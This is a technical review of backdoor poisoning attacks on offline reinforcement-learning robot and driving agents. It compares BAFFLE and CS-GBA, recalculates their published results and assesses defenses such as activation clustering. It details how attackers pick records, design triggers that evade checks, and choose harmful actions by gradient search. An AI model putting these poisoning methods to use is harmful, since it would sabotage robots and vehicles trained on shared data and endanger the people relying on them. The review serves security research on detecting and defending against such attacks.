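The return reported for each weak agent is the lowest among several learners. Gong and colleagues do not say which learner produced it or how the others did. Picking the lowest return also requires running the agents in the environment, although their attacker supposedly does not need access to it. This hardly matters for a public simulator, but someone poisoning data from a physical robot might have no way to check that the agent they trained to be weak performs badly.

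The robot figures are less extreme than they look, because the weak agents for Hopper and Walker2d earn more than random ones. D4RL's reference returns for agents that act at random are about −20 on Hopper, 2 on Walker2d and −280 on HalfCheetah. A Hopper return of 252 takes about 70 steps at the best agent's pace of 3.6 points per step, whereas episodes in D4RL's random Hopper data last 22 steps on average.

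HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so an ideal weak agent would run backward as fast as possible. But a return of −374 does not require much backward running, because the reward is forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. With six torques between −1 and 1, the torque penalty alone can lower the return by 600 points over an episode. A low return can also come from a learner that has failed to learn. Offline soft actor-critic, trained normally on the poisoned HalfCheetah data, had a return of −300 with no trigger present.

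### Good policies from negated rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues also trained offline learners on negated rewards in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), but to find out how much the learners depend on correct rewards. They tested IQL, CQL and ATAC (adversarially trained actor-critic), which is designed to evaluate its policy with unfavorable value estimates that still roughly fit the data. Many of the resulting agents walked and hopped well.

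The table gives their scores on D4RL's scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). Each pair shows the score with true rewards, then with negated rewards, averaged over ten training runs. On the same scale, BAFFLE's weak agents would score 8.4 on Hopper, 2.9 on Walker2d and −0.8 on HalfCheetah.

| Dataset | Logged behavior | IQL | CQL | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 57.4 → 63.0 | 85.0 → 89.0 | 84.8 → 91.5 |
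| hopper-medium-expert | 64.8 | 109.2 → 94.5 | 88.8 → 88.6 | 104.2 → 90.4 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 61.0 → 3.5 | 79.7 → 5.8 | 101.5 → 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 78.4 → 53.3 | 81.4 → 14.5 | 86.8 → 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 57.7 → 0.2 | 74.1 → 0.2 | 85.7 → 42.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 50.0 → 34.7 | 57.2 → 42.7 | 51.2 → 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 94.8 → 37.9 | 75.2 → 42.4 | 91.5 → 41.0 |

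On hopper-medium, all three learners did better with negated rewards than with true ones. On hopper-medium-expert, the ATAC agent trained on negated rewards stayed upright for 998 steps on average, while the logged episodes averaged 622. The main exceptions are the "replay" datasets, which contain data from many policies of different quality, and CQL on Walker2d.

Li and colleagues attribute the good scores to pessimism combined with competent data. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to actions that lead away from the logged states, which gives the agent an incentive to stay among them, which they call a survival instinct. In most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, longer episodes also have higher returns, because an episode that ends early usually ends in a fall. An agent that keeps to well-documented states therefore keeps walking, even if its rewards favor falling.

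A small grid world containing a key and some lava illustrates this. Logged trajectories end early if they touch the lava but can continue indefinitely if they reach the key. An agent that only imitated the data failed, but a pessimistic learner trained on zero, random or negated rewards still reached the key, because it assigned the lowest value to trajectories that were cut short.

HalfCheetah shows a weaker form of the effect. All its episodes last 1,000 steps, so staying among the logged states does not favor good running over bad. On the medium-expert data, negated rewards lowered the scores of all three learners to between 37.9 and 42.4, close to the 40.7 of the medium data alone. The learners seem to have learned nothing much worse than the worst behavior in the log, which was still competent running.

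### The theorem and its conditions

Write $\tilde r$ for the wrong reward and $V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}$ for the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under it. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ never leaving the data},$$

where leaving the data means taking an action in a state where the log has no record of it. Their theorem says that the resulting policy will be close to optimal under the true reward, and will rarely leave the data, if three conditions hold:

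- The data cover the states and actions that the truly best policy would visit.
- The learner is pessimistic enough.
- The data have a positive bias, meaning that any policy which nearly solves the constrained problem is also nearly optimal under the true reward. This must hold for every wrong reward under consideration.

The remaining error shrinks as the pessimism and the dataset grow.

The argument depends heavily on the condition of positive bias, which comes close to assuming that the constrained problem has only good solutions. The more substantial result is that pessimistic learners solve that problem without anyone programming the constraint. Li and colleagues prove this for ATAC and several other algorithms, but not for CQL or IQL, for which the evidence is experimental.

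### How both results can hold

For Hopper and Walker2d, it matters whether the log includes falls. With negated rewards of −3 per step, walking on forever is worth −300, while a fall that ends the episode after one more point of reward is worth −1. A learner that minimizes return therefore benefits from imitating any falls in the log. But before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed every record in which the robot fell, because otherwise an agent could stay within the data by falling.

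After this removal, pessimism prevents a fall only if it brings the fall's estimated value below −300. ATAC can do this, because its settings allow value estimates as low as −600 in this example, twice the worst discounted total that the rewards permit. An attacker would have no reason to remove the falls, and Li and colleagues did not report how their learners behave on negated rewards when the falls remain. Their Hopper and Walker2d scores therefore probably overstate how hard it is to train a weak agent.

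Removing the falls also lowered scores when the rewards were left unchanged. On walker2d-medium with true rewards, CQL's score dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, well below the 14.5 it scored with negated rewards. IQL's dropped from 78.4 to 39.3, compared with 53.3 for negated rewards. CQL's low score on Walker2d is therefore not evidence that it learned to fail. Li and colleagues suspect that value training becomes less stable without records that end an episode.

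The two papers also selected their agents by opposite criteria. Gong and colleagues kept the learner with the lowest return, while Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each learner, dataset and type of reward, and kept the one with the highest true score. On halfcheetah-medium, the best CQL setting was $\alpha = 0.1$ for true rewards and $\alpha = 100$ for negated ones, the least and most pessimistic values they tried. ATAC's best setting for negated rewards on that dataset was also its most pessimistic. Li and colleagues' scores therefore show how well a cautious learner can withstand wrong rewards, but not how badly the same learner could be made to perform.

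HalfCheetah allows the cleanest comparison because its episodes don't end early when the agent falls, so early termination cannot explain a gap in returns. Li and colleagues' negated-reward scores on halfcheetah-medium correspond to raw returns of about 4,000 to 5,000, while BAFFLE's weak agent earned −374 with a dataset of the same name. The weak agent most likely came from a learner, or a setting, with much less pessimism. Offline soft actor-critic is an obvious candidate because it has no safeguard against actions the dataset doesn't support.

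### What this means for an attacker

An attacker who trains the weak agent with a strongly pessimistic learner may get one that performs well. For example, the agent that CQL trained on halfcheetah-medium with negated rewards scored 42.7, slightly above the logged behavior. Poisoned records made with such an agent would pair the trigger with competent actions, so a victim that learned them perfectly would lose little return. The attack would fail, but its failure would not be evidence that the victim's defenses worked.

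A small drop under the trigger is therefore hard to interpret without the weak agent's own return. Wang and colleagues do not report that return in their 2026 study of deletion-activated backdoors. They trained each weak agent for 200,000 steps on negated rewards from 10% of the episodes, using the same algorithm family and settings as the victim. When they switch from TD3+BC to IQL, they change both the victim and the weak agent that supplies the bad actions, so either could cause a difference in the drop.

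The attacker also needs pessimism less than an ordinary user does, because terrible actions serve the attacker's goal and most untried torque combinations would probably disrupt a walking robot. Less pessimism should therefore make the weak agent more harmful, at least in tasks where the robot falls easily.

The attacker may not even need to train a weak agent. Random torques make a Hopper fall quickly, although a victim that averages over them would learn to apply close to zero torque. BackdooRL compared its failing agents with a passive one, but Gong and colleagues report no comparison with random or zero torques. In CS-GBA, Zhao and colleagues instead use the gradient of a value network to search for bad actions.

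The same survival instinct in the victim can help the attacker. If the attacker replaces a good action with a bad one but keeps the recorded next observation, the bad action appears to lead back to states that the dataset covers well, so a pessimistic learner has no reason to avoid it.

Wang and colleagues state that they did not test weak agents from a different algorithm family than the victim. In BAFFLE, Gong and colleagues appear to use one weak agent per task against all nine victims, so most victims must have learned from another algorithm's bad actions. But they did not vary the weak agent while keeping the victim fixed, so they could not measure the effect of the weak agent's algorithm. Li and colleagues also did not train TD3+BC or BCQ on negated rewards.

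A useful experiment would poison the same records with actions from several weak agents and train the same victim on each version. It should also measure how much the return falls when each weak agent takes control of a walking robot for 20 steps. Returns from full episodes, such as BAFFLE's 137 for Walker2d, measure how an agent performs from a standing start, but the trigger usually appears when the robot is already walking.

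## BAFFLE: poisoning 10% of the data for nine learners

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) introduced BAFFLE in *Mind Your Data! Hiding Backdoors in Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets* as a poisoning attack on four learners: CQL, BCQ, BEAR and behavior cloning. They added IQL, TD3+BC, offline soft actor-critic, AWAC and PLAS-P in the final version, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. AWAC imitates the logged actions and gives more weight to the better ones, much as IQL does. PLAS-P, like BCQ, relies on a generative model of the logged actions. Behavior cloning is the simplest of the nine because it only trains the policy to reproduce the logged actions and ignores the rewards.

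The attacker does not know which learner the developers will use, so one poisoned dataset per task has to work against all of them.

### How the attacker builds the records

Gong and colleagues choose the records at random because any selection rule could leave a pattern that makes the attack easier to detect. Random choice also spreads the trigger over the positions and speeds in the log, so the victim trains on it at every point of the stride.

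The median velocities in the robot trigger are meant to be inconspicuous, and they would pass a check on the range of each reading. A check for repeated values would be more likely to reveal the trigger, because at a poison fraction of 10%, 100,000 Walker2d records share exactly the same three numbers, which should almost never happen with continuous measurements. Using medians also has a drawback for the attacker, since Zhao and colleagues found signs that a Hopper agent can fail to distinguish such a trigger from ordinary states. Wang and colleagues instead use high values in six readings.

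The trigger does not have to be exact at deployment. When Gong and colleagues added noise to it, the drop in return changed by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but some changes were large. For IQL on Walker2d, the noise reduced the drop from 34.7% to 15.9%.

The white patch in Carla-Lane follows earlier backdoor attacks on video systems. Gong and colleagues wanted the reward for the weak agent's actions to be high enough to make them attractive, but thought that many very high rewards would look suspicious. They set it at the 75th percentile of the clean rewards, so a quarter of the clean records still have higher rewards and the poisoned ones do not stand out.

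### Normal performance on poisoned data

Gong and colleagues measured clean return at poison fractions of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, both when poisoned records replace ordinary ones and when the attacker adds them to the complete dataset. Clean return tends to fall as the fraction rises. They plot the results for 20% to 40% without printing the numbers, but give the average losses at 10%:

| Task | Loss of clean return at a 10% poison fraction |
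|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3% |
| Walker2d | 3.0% |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% |

Gong and colleagues chose 10% for the rest of the study because most agents still perform almost normally at that rate. In the four-learner version, performance fell by less than 5.1% in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and learner. The exception was BEAR on Hopper, which fell by about 35% and accounted for nearly all of that version's average loss on Hopper. They suggest that this may be ordinary instability, since other researchers have found that BEAR's results on Hopper vary a lot.

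BAFFLE attributes the general decline to the agent seeing fewer normal records during training. At 10% poisoning, this effect is small whether the attacker replaces records or adds them. Replacing 100,000 of Walker2d's million records leaves 90% of the training data normal, and adding 100,000 leaves 91%. Confusion between triggered and normal states could also lower the clean return, and it would grow with the number of poisoned records.

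The sweep gives a rough idea of how much of a dataset can be poisoned before its users might notice. It doesn't show the smallest fraction an attacker needs, because it includes no fraction between 0 and 10%. Even 10% is a lot of data, equivalent to at least 100 full episodes in Walker2d and at least 200 in Hopper.

Whether users would notice a loss in performance also depends on what they can compare it with. A developer who has only the poisoned dataset cannot train a clean agent as a reference. Published benchmark scores help for D4RL, but a new dataset from a physical robot has no such scores.

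### What the trigger does to each learner

The table gives the normalized drop in return for five of the nine learners, as reported by Gong and colleagues. The number before each slash is the drop when the trigger appears for one step in every 20, and the number after it is the drop when the trigger appears once and lasts 20 steps. The last column averages the 20-step drops over the four tasks.

| Learner | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Carla-Lane | Average, 20-step |
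|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 45.9 / 48.2% | 13.5 / 58.9% | 16.4 / 54.9% | 12.8 / 36.1% | 49.5% |
| IQL | 26.5 / ≈80% | 26.6 / 59.4% | 34.7 / 63.5% | 3.9 / 9.1% | 53.0% |
| BCQ | 48.0 / 57.8% | 28.4 / 52.1% | 34.1 / 61.8% | 18.4 / 54.4% | 56.5% |
| Behavior cloning | 80.0 / 86.4% | 22.1 / 41.3% | 59.0 / 76.2% | 6.4 / 35.5% | 59.9% |
| TD3+BC | 43.0 / 85.5% | 19.3 / 53.4% | 14.3 / 76.5% | 15.1 / 32.3% | 61.9% |

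(The ≈80% for IQL on Hopper follows from its four-task average.)

None of the five is immune. CQL has the smallest average drop, but the ranking changes from task to task. CQL and IQL lose more than behavior cloning on HalfCheetah and less on Hopper. Gong and colleagues average each return over 100 test episodes but don't report the spread across training runs, so a ten-point difference between two learners may not mean much. Some of their results look like noise, such as IQL on HalfCheetah losing 31.2% when the trigger appears every 50 steps but only 26.6% when it appears every 20.

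The Walker2d returns show the effect of the schedule in more detail:

| Learner | No trigger | Every 10 steps | Every 20 | Every 50 | 5 in a row | 10 in a row | 20 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,507 | 2,297 | 2,953 | 3,651 | 3,516 | 2,852 | 1,656 |
| IQL | 1,629 | 707 | 1,111 | 1,625 | 1,239 | 1,215 | 724 |
| BCQ | 2,883 | 1,230 | 1,946 | 2,482 | 2,095 | 2,079 | 1,185 |
| Behavior cloning | 835 | 445 | 423 | 608 | 445 | 415 | 303 |
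| TD3+BC | 2,946 | 869 | 2,543 | 2,931 | 2,076 | 2,095 | 796 |

CQL, IQL and TD3+BC lose almost none of their return when the trigger appears every 50 steps, but more than half when the same number of triggered steps comes in a row. Averaged over all nine learners, the reported drop in return rises from 28.3% to 63.2% on Hopper, from 12.9% to 53.9% on HalfCheetah and from 14.9% to 64.7% on Walker2d. This is likely because a walker can recover from one bad set of torques during the 49 normal steps that follow, but may have fallen after 20 bad sets in a row.

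Gong and colleagues say they select the trigger's starting step at random, but some of the 20-step drops are too large for that schedule. If every step of a 1,000-step episode were equally likely, an agent would on average earn about half its normal return before the trigger appeared. Even if it then behaved like the weak agent until the end, the normalized drop would be only about 50%. In Hopper, an immediate fall would raise the drop to roughly 55%.

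With the trigger, TD3+BC's return on Hopper drops by 85.5%, to 732. It normally earns that much in about 205 steps, so the trigger must on average have appeared in the first fifth of the episode. Perhaps Gong and colleagues drew the starting step from an early window, or reused one early starting step for many episodes. Either way, the 20-step figures depend on how early the trigger appeared as well as how badly the agent behaved, so they shouldn't be taken as the effect of a trigger at a typical moment.

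A trigger can do more damage when the attacker watches the agent and chooses when to show it. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained driving policies for a simple racing game and implanted a trigger, a small red patch, that makes the car accelerate. The attacker could show the trigger for 100 steps. When those steps were chosen at random, the average reward fell only from 833 to 795. When the attacker waited until the policy was almost certain of some other action, such as turning left in a sharp bend, it fell to −4,732. BAFFLE's trigger schedules ignore what the robot is doing, so its results probably understate the damage a well-timed trigger could do.

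### How much of the drop comes from the backdoor

False sensor readings can disturb even an unpoisoned agent, so Gong and colleagues showed the trigger to agents trained on clean data, for one step in every 20. Their average return fell by 3.3%, compared with 27.4% for the poisoned agents on the same schedule. The clean agents lost 4.0% on the robot tasks and 1.3% in Carla-Lane, where the patch covers a tiny part of the image.

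On this schedule, then, the false readings explain at most about an eighth of the damage, and the backdoor explains most of the rest.

The control does not cover the 20-step trigger, which produces the headline results. During that time, the robot's real velocities change while three of the readings stay frozen. One such step probably has little effect on an unpoisoned walker, but 20 may well make it stumble. The frozen readings alone could therefore cause part of the 50% to 65% drops on the robot tasks. Running the clean agents on all six schedules would settle this without any new training.

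### Behavior cloning learns the backdoor without rewards

The behavior cloning results are the most informative about how the attack works, because this learner never uses rewards and so BAFFLE's raised reward cannot influence it. Its return still falls by 59.9% on average under the 20-step trigger. It falls from 3,544 to 699 on Hopper and from 4,174 to 2,296 on HalfCheetah, so the drop is not limited to Walker2d, where the learner performs poorly to begin with.

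Pairing the trigger with a bad action is therefore enough to plant the backdoor. The policy learns to reproduce the weak agent's action when the trigger is present, just as it learns to reproduce good actions otherwise. Without the trigger, its behavior changes little. In the four-learner version, behavior cloning lost less than 5.1% of its clean return on every task.

This agrees with the earlier calculations for an easily recognized trigger, but it doesn't prove that CQL and IQL learn the backdoor in the same way. They do use rewards, so the raised reward may contribute.

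Kalra and colleagues provide stronger evidence that imitation alone can implant a backdoor. They used demonstrations from a well-trained agent in a racing game with five possible actions. They added a 3×3-pixel red patch to 5% of the frames in which the agent accelerates, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. They left the actions unchanged, and the data contained no rewards to raise.

| Patch added to the training data | Average reward without the trigger | Patched frames on which the policy accelerates |
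|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 30.8% |
| Red | 839 | 96.5% |
| Random noise | 837 | 80.4% |

The poisoned policies were almost indistinguishable from the clean one until the patch appeared. Average reward stayed roughly stable until the patch was on 70% to 80% of the acceleration frames, or about a third of all the data. The policies tolerated this much poison partly because every poisoned frame in this attack still shows a correct action. Choosing one of five actions when a bright patch appears is also easier to learn than producing different torques for every position of a robot. So we can't assume that poisoning 2.31% of the data would be enough for BAFFLE.

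In the final version of BAFFLE, PLAS-P loses 65.3%, AWAC 63.4% and TD3+BC 61.9% under the 20-step trigger, all slightly more than behavior cloning. These results contradict Gong and colleagues' conclusion that behavior cloning is more vulnerable than the other learners. That conclusion held in their first version, where behavior cloning's drop averaged 42.9% over the six schedules, compared with 34.1% for BCQ, 31.4% for BEAR and 26.3% for CQL.

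These three learners also keep their policies close to the logged actions, while CQL, which lowers value estimates instead, loses less. The averages somewhat support the prediction that reliance on imitation makes the trigger more effective. But the HalfCheetah results contradict it, and the early triggers and missing training spread further weaken the comparison.

### Errors in the published results

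Anyone with the weak agents' returns can recalculate the percentages in the main results table. Most of them are right, but several are not:

| Entry | Printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| CQL on Hopper, clean return | 3,075 | about 3,530 |
| Hopper average return, trigger every 10 steps | 1,201 | 1,436 |
| Walker2d average return, trigger every 20 steps | 1,522 | 1,613 |
| Behavior cloning on Hopper, drop for 10-step trigger | 74.5% | 83.7% |
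| BEAR on HalfCheetah, drop for 20-step trigger | 78.9% | 52.0% |
| HalfCheetah average drop, 20-step trigger | 53.9% | 51.0% |
| IQL on Walker2d, drop for 20-step trigger | 63.5% | 60.7% |
| IQL on Carla-Lane, drop for 5-step trigger | 23.0% | 3.2% |

Gong and colleagues evidently swapped CQL's clean Hopper return with the average for the four learners, and the wrong CQL figure, 3,075, stayed in the final version. All six of CQL's Hopper percentages fit a clean return of about 3,530, and the 2022 version prints exactly 3,530 as the four-learner average. If CQL's clean return is 3,530, the four returns actually average 3,075. The table reports that a 5-step trigger causes a 6.4% drop, which fits the corrected clean return, but the triggered return of 3,321 is higher than the printed 3,075.

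All six percentages for BEAR on HalfCheetah are about one and a half times too large. Correcting them lowers BEAR's four-task average under the 20-step trigger from 61.0% to 54.3%. In the Hopper average for the 10-step interval, only the return is wrong, and the 45.8% drop printed beside it matches the rows.

These errors don't overturn the main finding. They nearly cancel, so correcting them changes the average in the control experiment only from 27.4% to 27.7%. Individual cells can still be wrong, so a cell is worth recalculating before quoting it.

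A correctly calculated percentage can also mislead if the agent never learned the task. Offline soft actor-critic has a clean return of −300 on HalfCheetah. Its return falls to −325 under the 20-step trigger, and this 25-point difference counts as a 33.8% drop because the weak agent's return of −374 is so close to the clean return. On Hopper, its return is 496 with no trigger and between 449 and 527 on every trigger schedule. Its average drop of 44.0% is the lowest of the nine learners, but this doesn't show that it resists the attack.

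Carla-Lane has the same problem on a larger scale. Five of the nine learners have clean returns below 50, while CQL and IQL earn about 420 and behavior cloning 400. Poisoning lowers clean returns by only 0.7% on average, so most of those five probably drove poorly before the attack. The published average loss of 47.4% with the trigger present includes all nine learners. CQL, IQL and behavior cloning alone lose about 26% on average, and IQL loses only 41 points out of 420.

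### The reviewers' objections

The symposium's program committee published a summary of its reviews with the paper. The reviewers liked the broad evaluation and the new threat model, but raised three concerns: the technical novelty was shallow, the paper did not test the attack against the best available defenses, and its choice of what to poison was arbitrary. Gong and colleagues agreed with the assessment and replied to each point.

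On novelty, the reviewers noted that the idea of training a weak agent comes from BackdooRL. Gong and colleagues answered that BackdooRL's attacker can collect as many games as needed, while theirs has only a fixed log, and that they introduced the raised reward for this reason. The behavior cloning results weaken this answer, since behavior cloning acquires the backdoor without the raised reward. Gong and colleagues also said that inserting a backdoor by imitation learning cut normal performance on Walker2d by about 43%. Behavior cloning is also imitation learning and lost far less performance on BAFFLE's own data, so the damage probably depends on how the attacker uses imitation.

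Gong and colleagues tested a defense that Bharti and colleagues had published in 2022 for agents with backdoors. When the trigger appeared every 20 steps, the defense improved most returns only slightly. CQL's return rose from 2,024 to 2,191 on Hopper but fell from 2,953 to 2,890 on Walker2d. There were exceptions, such as BEAR on HalfCheetah, which recovered from 3,090 to 4,021, close to its clean return of 4,100. Gong and colleagues conclude that the defense reduces the damage but does not remove the backdoor, and they acknowledge that other defenses might work better. Fine-tuning on the clean records that the poison had replaced, for a tenth of the original training time, did not remove the backdoor either.

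The BAFFLE paper also tests activation clustering as a way to detect the poisoned observations. For each observation, this method compresses the activity of the network's last hidden layer to three numbers, then splits the results into two groups. It flags a group as poisoned if it contains less than 35% of the observations. On Hopper, an average of 10.4% of the flagged observations were poisoned. Flagging at random would do about as well if a tenth of the tested observations were poisoned, as in the training data.

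But the method worked well on some agents. With CQL, it found every poisoned observation on Carla-Lane and flagged no clean ones. On Walker2d, it found 70.0% of the poisoned observations, and 98.7% of its flags were correct. A developer could therefore train CQL on a suspicious dataset just to inspect it, even if the final agent will use another learner. This would not be a reliable safeguard, because the method found nothing with CQL on HalfCheetah.

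The third objection was to choosing the poisoned data at random. Gong and colleagues argued that random selection is harder to detect, but conceded that an attacker who chose the data strategically might do more damage.

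## CS-GBA: a 5% poison fraction aimed at influential records

In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues published CS-GBA (critical sample-based gradient-guided backdoor attack), which targets influential records instead of random ones. It poisons 5% of the dataset, half of BAFFLE's fraction. They tested it on CQL, IQL and BCQ with the medium datasets for Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

The attacker first trains an ordinary agent on the untouched dataset and keeps its policy and Q-network, then ranks every record by its TD error under that Q-network and rewrites the top 5% (50,000 records in a dataset of a million). As in BAFFLE, each rewritten record gets a trigger, a bad action and a raised reward. CS-GBA differs from BAFFLE in which records the attacker picks, what the trigger looks like and where the bad actions come from.

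### Why a record with a large TD error has more pull

Write $\delta$ for a record's TD error, the target minus the current value $Q(s,a)$. Training minimizes the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ by adjusting the network's weights $\theta$, with the target held fixed during each update. The gradient of the error is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 = -\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a),$$

so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$. If two records have equally large Q-gradients, one with a TD error of 20 moves the weights ten times as far as one with a TD error of 2. Because the network shares its weights among all states, the larger step also changes the values of other states more.

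That describes a single step. For the effect on the fully trained network, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model changes when one data point gets slightly more weight. For a Q-network the answer is approximately

$$\delta\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a),$$

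where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Qiu and colleagues drop $H^{-1}$ because it is too expensive to compute for a large network. They also assume that the size of the Q-gradient varies smoothly, which leaves the TD error as the measure of influence.

The dropped matrix accounts for how strongly the other records constrain a value. If a table stores the Q-values and $n$ records share one entry, counting one of them twice shifts that entry by about $\delta/n$. A record with a TD error of 20 in a group of 1,000 shifts its entry by 0.02, while a record with a TD error of 2 in a group of 10 shifts its entry by 0.2. Ranking by TD error alone wrongly places the first record above the second.

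A more basic difficulty is that the attacker ranks the original records and then changes them. The poisoned record keeps its next observation, so its new TD error under the attacker's network is

$$\tilde\delta = \delta + (r_h - r) + \big[Q(s,a) - Q(\tilde s, a_w)\big].$$

If the walker's states are worth 300 and the network values the bad action in the triggered state at 290, raising the reward from 3 to 4 makes the new error $\delta + 11$. A record that originally turned out 20 points better than expected now has an error of 31 and pulls the bad action's value up strongly, while one that turned out 20 points worse has an error of −9 and pulls the value down. Qiu and colleagues rank records by the size of the error regardless of its sign, which mixes both kinds. The learner may still copy the bad action in the second case, since it may be the only action logged with that trigger, but the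 large TD error would not be the reason.

The idea of ranking records this way comes from online reinforcement learning. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) trained agents on Atari games and replayed records with large TD errors more often, which made learning about twice as fast. Their algorithm updates a record's error each time the agent replays it. In CS-GBA, the attacker computes the errors once, on a fully trained network, and the victim then trains from scratch. The records with the largest errors on the attacker's network may therefore not be the ones that most affect the victim's learning.

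Schaul and colleagues also warn that TD error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy or when the network cannot fit a record. They chose records partly at random because always replaying those with the largest errors concentrated training on a small subset and encouraged overfitting. CS-GBA instead takes the 5% of records with the largest errors, with no random choice. In a nearly deterministic simulator, many of those records probably come from the moments around a fall, where the value drops from hundreds of points to zero within a few steps.

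If so, the attacker is planting the trigger in poses that a competent walker rarely adopts. *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (2021) similarly argues that, in ordinary training, a record matters less if the agent will rarely need it, even when its TD error is large. The derivation therefore gives a reason to try ranking records by TD error, but whether this beats random choice has to be tested experimentally.

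### A trigger built from readings that do not go together

CS-GBA's trigger takes several readings that are not high at the same time in normal motion and sets each near its 95th percentile. This is like an aircraft reporting both a high altitude and a high outside air pressure, which are each normal alone but not together. Zhao and colleagues call the trigger correlation-breaking and expect it to stay statistically concealed.

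How well the trigger is hidden depends on how the developer checks the data. Suppose two readings follow bell curves and the trigger sets both to their 95th percentile. If the readings are independent, 6.7% of clean pairs are at least as unusual as the trigger. With a correlation of −0.5, the figure is about 0.4%, and with a correlation of −0.9, it is about two in a trillion. A developer who checks each reading separately would notice nothing, while one who checks pairs could easily find the poisoned records if the correlation is strongly negative. BAFFLE's trigger, by contrast, sets every reading to its median, which is about as typical as a combination can be.

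Zhao and colleagues choose trigger readings that are physically incompatible, which helps the Q-network recognize the trigger. The same incompatibility would expose the trigger if, as Wang and colleagues expect, detectors on real systems reject physically inconsistent readings. Zhao and colleagues measure stealth by clean return and do not run a detector on the poisoned data.

The trigger also doesn't quite match the usual idea of an in-distribution trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) defines one as a set of conditions that fits the environment's expected distribution but almost never occurs naturally. A combination that the robot's body cannot produce does not fit that distribution. An attacker could not create it by pushing the robot and would have to change the sensor readings.

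### Does the cited evidence support the claim about unusual triggers?

Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier attacks struggle against conservative learners partly because the attacks' triggers are out-of-distribution and easy to detect. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, gives little support to that argument because it includes no offline learners. Its agents train in live environments with ordinary online algorithms that have no penalty for unsupported actions.

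Ashcraft and colleagues, however, describe out-of-distribution triggers as easy to hide and easy for models to learn. They prefer in-distribution triggers because an attacker can set them off in the real environment without access to the agent's inputs. CS-GBA's trigger lacks this advantage.

Two of their tasks, in which an agent crosses a grid without stepping on lava, allow a rough comparison. In LavaWorld, the trigger replaces all the numbers in the observation with values the agent would never normally see. In Randomized LavaWorld, the trigger is a plus sign made of five lava squares, which could occur by chance but rarely does. The table gives the share of trained agents that succeeded in at least 95% of episodes.

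| Task | Clean agents, normal task | Backdoored agents, normal task | Backdoored agents, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld (unnatural trigger) | 92.2% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld (natural trigger) | 100.0% | 83.9% | 13.4% |

The natural trigger was harder to learn and reduced normal performance more, although the underlying task was no harder for clean agents. But in a third task, 239 of 240 backdoored agents learned a natural trigger formed by two moving blocks near a simulated car.

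Ashcraft and colleagues do support the narrower claim, which CS-GBA also relies on, that a trigger resembling normal observations can spoil clean behavior. In a memory task with colored walls, their backdoored agents often misbehaved when the colors only resembled the trigger. They reduced the problem by training the agents to behave normally on these near misses. An attacker poisoning an offline dataset could do the same by adding near misses with good actions, but would have to alter more records.

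### Finding bad actions by following the Q-network downhill

BAFFLE's attacker needs a weak agent, and training one can go wrong when the learner is too pessimistic. CS-GBA avoids this step. The attacker takes a state and computes the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the action. In Walker2d this gradient has six numbers, one for each torque, which show how the estimated return would change if that torque increased slightly. Moving the action against the gradient,

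$$a \leftarrow a - \rho\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

with a small step size $\rho$, lowers its estimated value. Zhao and colleagues keep the search close to the logged actions because they expect CQL to suppress anything unfamiliar.

The method depends on the Q-network's estimates for actions missing from the dataset, which are the estimates offline learners get wrong. CQL also lowers the values of unsupported actions whether or not they are harmful, so with a CQL network, moving toward lower Q-values may partly lead to unfamiliar actions instead of dangerous ones. Staying close to the data reduces this error but also limits how bad the action can be.

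### Results on Walker2d and Hopper

The table gives the average returns of agents trained on data poisoned with CS-GBA at 5%.

| Trigger schedule | Walker2d, CQL | Walker2d, IQL | Walker2d, BCQ | Hopper, CQL | Hopper, IQL | Hopper, BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 3,430 | 1,429 | 2,035 | 1,941 | 1,057 | 2,174 |
| Every 10 steps | 452 | 141 | 372 | 33 | 35 | 1,139 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,166 | 877 | 1,078 | 1,377 | 942 | 1,605 |
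| Every 50 steps | 3,176 | 1,061 | 1,518 | 1,930 | 997 | 2,060 |
| 5 in a row | 1,973 | 864 | 1,469 | 1,314 | 981 | 2,056 |
| 10 in a row | 1,769 | 842 | 1,286 | 1,236 | 857 | 1,935 |
| 20 in a row | 1,791 | 829 | 1,169 | 1,256 | 826 | 1,872 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize their result for CQL on Walker2d, where a trigger every ten steps cuts the return from 3,430 to 452, a drop of 87%. In their rerun of BAFFLE, which used twice as much poison, the return was 1,336 on the same schedule. But with a trigger every 20 steps, the return is 3,166 under CS-GBA, a drop of only 8%, and 3,234 under BAFFLE. The robot can apparently recover from one bad step if 19 normal ones follow, but often not if only nine do.

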